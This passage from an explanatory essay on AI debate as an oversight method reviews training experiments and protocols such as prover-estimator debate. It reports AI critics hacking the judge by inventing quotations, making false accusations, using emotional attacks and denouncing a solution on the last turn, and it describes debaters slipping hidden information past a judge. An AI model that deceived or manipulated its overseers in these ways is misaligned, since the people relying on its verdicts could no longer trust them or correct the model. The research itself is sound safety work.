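With a critic, the solver no longer used these tricks, and its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The gain is small, but accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. That stability matters on tasks without an answer key, where a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

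The critic, however, learned some of the tactics that had troubled OpenAI's team. One was to call a problem ambiguous, for example about whether a number had to be real or could be complex. This occasionally won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority. When the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, it gradually stopped doing so, because it received more reward when the judge rejected them.

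In early runs with no word limit, the critic's statements grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate training probably leads players to hack the judge by default, unless developers restrict them. OpenAI's character limits may likewise have made its judges harder to fool.

The critic's tactics became bolder when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. The critic invented quotations and falsely said that the solver had misread the problem. Software that marks genuine quotations, as in Michael and colleagues' debates, could catch the invented quotations but not every false claim. Letting the solver reply to the criticism improved the weak judge's verdicts, even though the solver's replies also contained words in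 capitals and accusations.

A solver told to give wrong answers gradually ignored the instruction, apparently because correct solutions were an easier way to win. This supports the original claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a critic told to mislead the weak judge kept inventing errors throughout training, which is evidence against the claim, at least when the judge is weak.

OpenAI's team wanted honesty to win whichever side a debater was on. A lower standard may be enough if the debate is only meant to train a good solver. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that the developer keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the rest. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. A person reading such a debate would have little reason to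 trust the critic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also concede that a word limit may stop the critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

Another group had reported similarly mixed results in July 2026. It trained the open-weight model Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics. The solver's accuracy rose, and with a weak judge, debate produced better answers than training the solver alone. But the critic also learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

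When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. OpenAI's simultaneous turns were meant to remove this advantage of having the last word. A stronger judge slowed the critic's shift to this tactic but did not prevent it.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in the July experiment had nearly mastered the easier problems before training, and that the researchers had restricted its reasoning to make the task harder. Their own model still had more to learn. The July plots also came from a single run of each version, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to the problems, the models, the rules or chance.

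*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests why results vary so much. In tests without training, debate helped an AI judge in three of five model pairings on programming problems and abstract puzzles. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. OpenAI's rules depended on much the same conditions.

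None of these training experiments tested arguments too long for both debaters to understand. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, and the debates ended after one criticism or one reply. But the researchers found a related difficulty in a separate test, where they trained the critic with the correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge was too stubborn or inconsistent, which would be a different problem from a flaw that neither debater can find.

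## Have later debate protocols solved the problem of hidden flaws?

Since 2023, researchers have designed protocols in which a dishonest debater gains nothing on average from an argument whose flaw neither side can find. They have not found a way to accept every honest argument that a judge cannot tell apart from a flawed one of this kind.

### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, which drops the earlier assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. As in the 2026 version of cross-examination, one debater writes out every step behind an answer, and the judge checks only the step that the opponent disputes.

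*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the setting with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. A model follows a written plan to find studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, and combine the results of the rest. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgement, so a person checking the whole review might have to make thousands of these judgements. In the debate, the model predicts how a person would judge each case, and a person judges only the case that the opponent disputes.

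Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest debater can win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same no matter how long the work is.

That fixed number can still be large. People's judgements vary, so in one version the debaters state probabilities, and the judge must ask the same question many times to test whether a stated probability is right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reproduces the rules for this version. The judge takes 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150 times a measure of how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in the probabilities. If that measure is 1, the judge needs about 20 million samples. Such proofs seldom try to keep these numbers small, so a practical version might need far fewer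 samples.

A flaw can't stay hidden in this protocol, because every step is written out and the honest debater has time to check them all. But the honest debater must be able to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works. The protocol therefore stays roughly within the MA limit that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, although it greatly reduces how much of the argument the judge has to read.

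### When the full argument is too long

A model's reasoning may be far too long to write out in a form a person could follow. If a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step takes 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person, the full explanation has a million steps.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers expanding only the disputed step. The opponent picks one of the 1,000 steps, the first debater expands it, and the opponent picks one of the smaller steps for the judge to check. The first debater then writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But this brings back the problem of hidden flaws, because neither side may be able to tell which of the first 1,000 steps is false.

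The post explores a way to test whether a debater can answer the kind of question it claims to have answered. In the RSA example, the liar claims that a huge number has no factor in a certain range. The opponent can multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of the liar about the product. Because the opponent knows the factors, it can prove to the judge when an answer is wrong.

This works because multiplying primes is much easier than recovering them from the product. For some other problems, the opponent can't make a test question with a known answer. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns any input into a scrambled output that is practically impossible to reverse. If the problem is to find an input that gives one particular output, the opponent would have to solve it to know the answer. An opponent who may choose the output can easily make a test by picking any input and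 computing its output.

A reader of the post pointed out that the copy could answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against the liar only if the test questions were about as hard as the original ones, and that nobody knew how to state that condition usefully. According to the same reply, a different protocol with better properties was coming soon.

### Making the liar look for the error

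That protocol was presumably prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2025. Under OpenAI's rules, the honest debater had to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In the new protocol, the critic only has to estimate the probability that each part of the argument is true, and the debater who made the argument has to find a mistake in those probabilities.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the debater who makes the argument the prover and the critic the estimator. A debate works like this:

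1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points.
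5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

The prover also gets a small reward at the start if the estimator's probability agrees with the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Each round is worth more than the one before by a factor of ρ (rho), so an estimator that lies early loses more when the prover exposes the lie later. The argument must also be stable enough that if no sub-claim's probability is off by more than ε, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρε.

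### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

In the earlier example of a claim that is true if most of 99 papers support it, the prover makes one sub-claim for each paper, and a person checks one of these sub-claims. With ρ = 4, the opening agreement is worth 1/16 of a point, the comparison in step 4 is worth up to 1/4, and the human check is worth up to 1. If both sides are honest and the claim is true, the prover finishes with 1/16 of a point.

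Now suppose the claim is true but the estimator gives it a probability of zero. The prover loses the opening reward. To avoid contradicting itself, the estimator must then doubt enough papers to make a majority impossible:

| | 66 papers support the claim | 50 papers support the claim |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers the estimator must call wrong | 17 of 66 | 1 of 50 |
| Doubt about each paper, if spread evenly | 26% | 2% |
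| Prover's points after the human check | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Prover's points if the estimator is honest | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

With 66 papers, the prover can pick any of them, say that the estimator's probability is too low, and gain 0.26 when the person confirms that the paper supports the claim. The estimator would have lost much less by being honest. It could also admit in step 3 that the papers are sound, but it would then lose 0.25 in the comparison with its opening probability.

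With 50 papers, the estimator is only 2% off on each one. The prover gains 0.02, less than it would have received from an honest estimator, so the estimator benefits from rejecting a true claim.

Setting ρ to 50 would make this lie unprofitable, because the opening reward would shrink to 1/2,500 of a point. But the difference in reward between right and wrong answers would also shrink, and training would need many more debates to detect it. The number needed grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of times the prover splits a claim. For ten splits, it is about a million debates if ρ is 4 and about 10¹⁷ if ρ is 50.

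The protocol saves no human judgements on a step-by-step proof. If the prover repeatedly splits the proof into two halves that must both be correct, ρ is 2, and ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 single steps. The protocol also needs about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 debates, so checking every step would take no more human judgements.

### Why a lost flaw no longer helps a liar

A lying prover might split a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, without either side knowing which. The estimator can assign a probability of zero to the main claim and 90% to each sub-claim. These probabilities are consistent because the estimator also assigns a probability of 100% to exactly one sub-claim being false.

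The prover now has to pick a sub-claim and say whether the 90% is too low or too high. If it says "too low" and a person checks the sub-claim, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, so its average gain is zero. Its average gain from saying "too high" is also zero. A prover that knew where the flaw was could pick a true sub-claim and gain 0.1 every time, but an estimator with the same knowledge would have given that sub-claim a higher probability.

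Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any strategy the prover chooses, some estimator can use limited extra computation to ensure that the prover gains almost nothing on average by lying. The argument doesn't have to be stable, but the estimator must know roughly what the prover knows. Irving acknowledged in the discussion of the protocol that a stronger or very different model might make arguments that the estimator could not defend against.

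The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing one needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. The estimator's computation also grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims, about a billion for ten, and about 10⁸⁹ for the 99 papers. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so lying may still help a debater on some of them.

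The main theorem in the first preprint contained an error because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the revision in July 2026.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes praised the technical work when the protocol came out, but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. In her view, the protocol does not solve the examples from the December 2020 report.

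Her objection rests on the difference between soundness, which means that false answers lose, and completeness, which means that true answers win. Barnes had always considered hidden flaws a problem of completeness. A judge can achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty is accepting honest arguments that the judge can't distinguish from dishonest ones.

For example, the proof that the 2020 report's primality test works depends on every step. It is therefore unstable if the prover breaks it down in the obvious way, and a dishonest estimator can reject it by doubting each step slightly. But both debaters understand the mathematics well enough to tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, and they have no similarly quick way to find the factors of RSA-2048. Barnes wanted a protocol that could use this difference to accept the proof and reject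 the false claim about factors.

One participant in the discussion replied that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had probably not realised that such arguments threatened only completeness, so the result should considerably change their views. This is a fair point about soundness, because the new protocol removes a liar's reward for using an obfuscated argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also defend the stability requirement. They argue that human judgements are imprecise, so people should distrust a conclusion that holds only if every judgement in a long series is exactly right. The prover needs only one stable argument, even if many unstable ones exist, and training rewards it for finding one. If no stable argument exists, the prover's average reward stays low, so the developer can see that training has failed.

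Independent evidence can provide this stability. Suppose each of three pieces of evidence has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that most of the pieces are wrong is 2.8%. With five pieces, it falls to about 0.9%. But if all the pieces rely on the same faulty measurement, adding more like them doesn't help, and a judge may not know that they share a source.

Some questions don't seem to have independent evidence. In one suggested test, the debaters argue about whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. They can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater would then have to argue about which proof a textbook writer would find more natural, and it is unclear what several independent pieces of evidence for that would look like.

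For other questions, a small change in an estimate can reverse the answer. In a population of billions, the largest person is very likely to belong to the sex with the higher average size, even if the averages differ only slightly. A debater who infers the largest person's sex from the chance that a random man is larger than a random woman will therefore reach opposite conclusions at 49% and 51%. Measuring the largest people directly would avoid this problem, but the debaters may not have those measurements.

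Barnes is right about her own examples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their protocol cannot tell true arguments from false ones when both are unstable, and therefore rejects both. They suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and prover-estimator debate for less exact ones. This could work for the primality test, but it would not help with the intuitions about physics that OpenAI's debaters struggled to put into words. Nobody has measured how many important questions have stable arguments.

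### Is stability unavoidable?

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. After the first debater splits a claim into sub-claims, the opponent can win immediately by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, with carefully chosen odds, and the debate continues with that one.

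The opponent only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not know which are false or estimate their probabilities. In each round, a false claim leads to another false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Suppose a debater splits claims three times, into 99 parts each time, with ρ = 4. The bottom of the full tree has 970,299 claims, but one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, and 300 debates have at least a 99% chance of exposing it at least once. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, not just on average, whatever the other debater does.

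Li and colleagues also proved that changing the rules would not remove the stability requirement as long as the protocol treats human judgement as a black box, meaning something debaters can learn about only by asking it questions. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d judgements to reliably find a lie in an argument of a given sensitivity. This count includes the questions debaters ask, so a helpful opponent cannot get around the limit.

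This leaves some room for what Barnes wanted, because debaters who understand a subject may know which lemmas are correct without working through every human judgement behind them. Li and colleagues suggest that a future protocol might use the opponent's ability to solve the same problems as the first debater, but they don't have such a protocol yet.

Researchers have run into the same barrier without using debate. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider a model that has to convince a judge, with no opponent. Their method works if the final answer stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. If that fraction is 1%, the judge needs to check on the order of 100 judgements, however many there are in total. The method is similar to Barnes's suggestion to Filan that a judge could check random parts of one model's argument, but more formal.

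Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust by rewording a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This can correct random mistakes in individual judgements, but it doesn't change an argument in which every step has to be true. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this kind works for all computations. If the result depends on every answer from an unpredictable source, the judge has to check every answer.

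Theorists have made more progress on a separate problem, the judge's reading time. Using their 2026 version of cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. But the proof relies on debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't help with hidden flaws.

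A debater may use even a flawless argument for a dishonest purpose. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can often choose among several true arguments and use that choice to influence what the judge believes about something else. In doubly-efficient debate, a debater can also shift its stated probabilities by amounts too small for the judge to penalise. The information it conveys this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while the verdict remains correct. They propose checking for small deviations that persist over many rounds, which limits this strategy but not every hidden use of a debate.

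### An attempt to train models

Experiments are needed to show whether models can learn the strategies in these proofs. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions from the QuALITY reading-comprehension data set. The prover had to break a claim such as "this is the correct answer" into sub-claims, and the estimator gave each one a probability. Both started as copies of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Guan and Hou used GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 instead of a human judge, and took a majority vote over several checks.

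The estimator's reward was −(y − p)², where p was the probability it gave a sub-claim and y was 1 if the sub-claim was true and 0 if false. Like OpenAI's scoring rule, this rewards stating one's real uncertainty. The prover was rewarded for finding sub-claims on which the estimator was wrong and for breakdowns that led to correct final answers. The estimator trained after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth, so that the estimator had time to adapt to each version of the prover, as the theory requires.

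Neither model learned much in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its scores fluctuated without clearly improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

A debate from the 3-billion-parameter version suggests why. The prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly every sub-claim a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the whole passage. If the sub-claims don't bear on the main claim, the estimator's probabilities for them can be perfectly accurate and still not help determine the answer.

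Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives do not reliably lead models to learn the intended strategies. Their experiment supports this for small models with this training method, even though the estimator's task was easier in one respect than in the original protocol. It received a verdict on every sub-claim, not just the last one. Guan and Hou also call the failures structural and not a result of the models' size, but their evidence is too weak to show this, because all their models were small by 2026 standards and the debates were short. Kenton and colleagues' stronger model did learn from a simpler form of debate that same year.

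Guan and Hou did not test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, and they say their results do not refute the protocol. They propose training the estimator alone on clear, checkable sub-claims until its probabilities are accurate, then training the two models together, and adding deep arguments with hidden flaws only once that joint training is stable.
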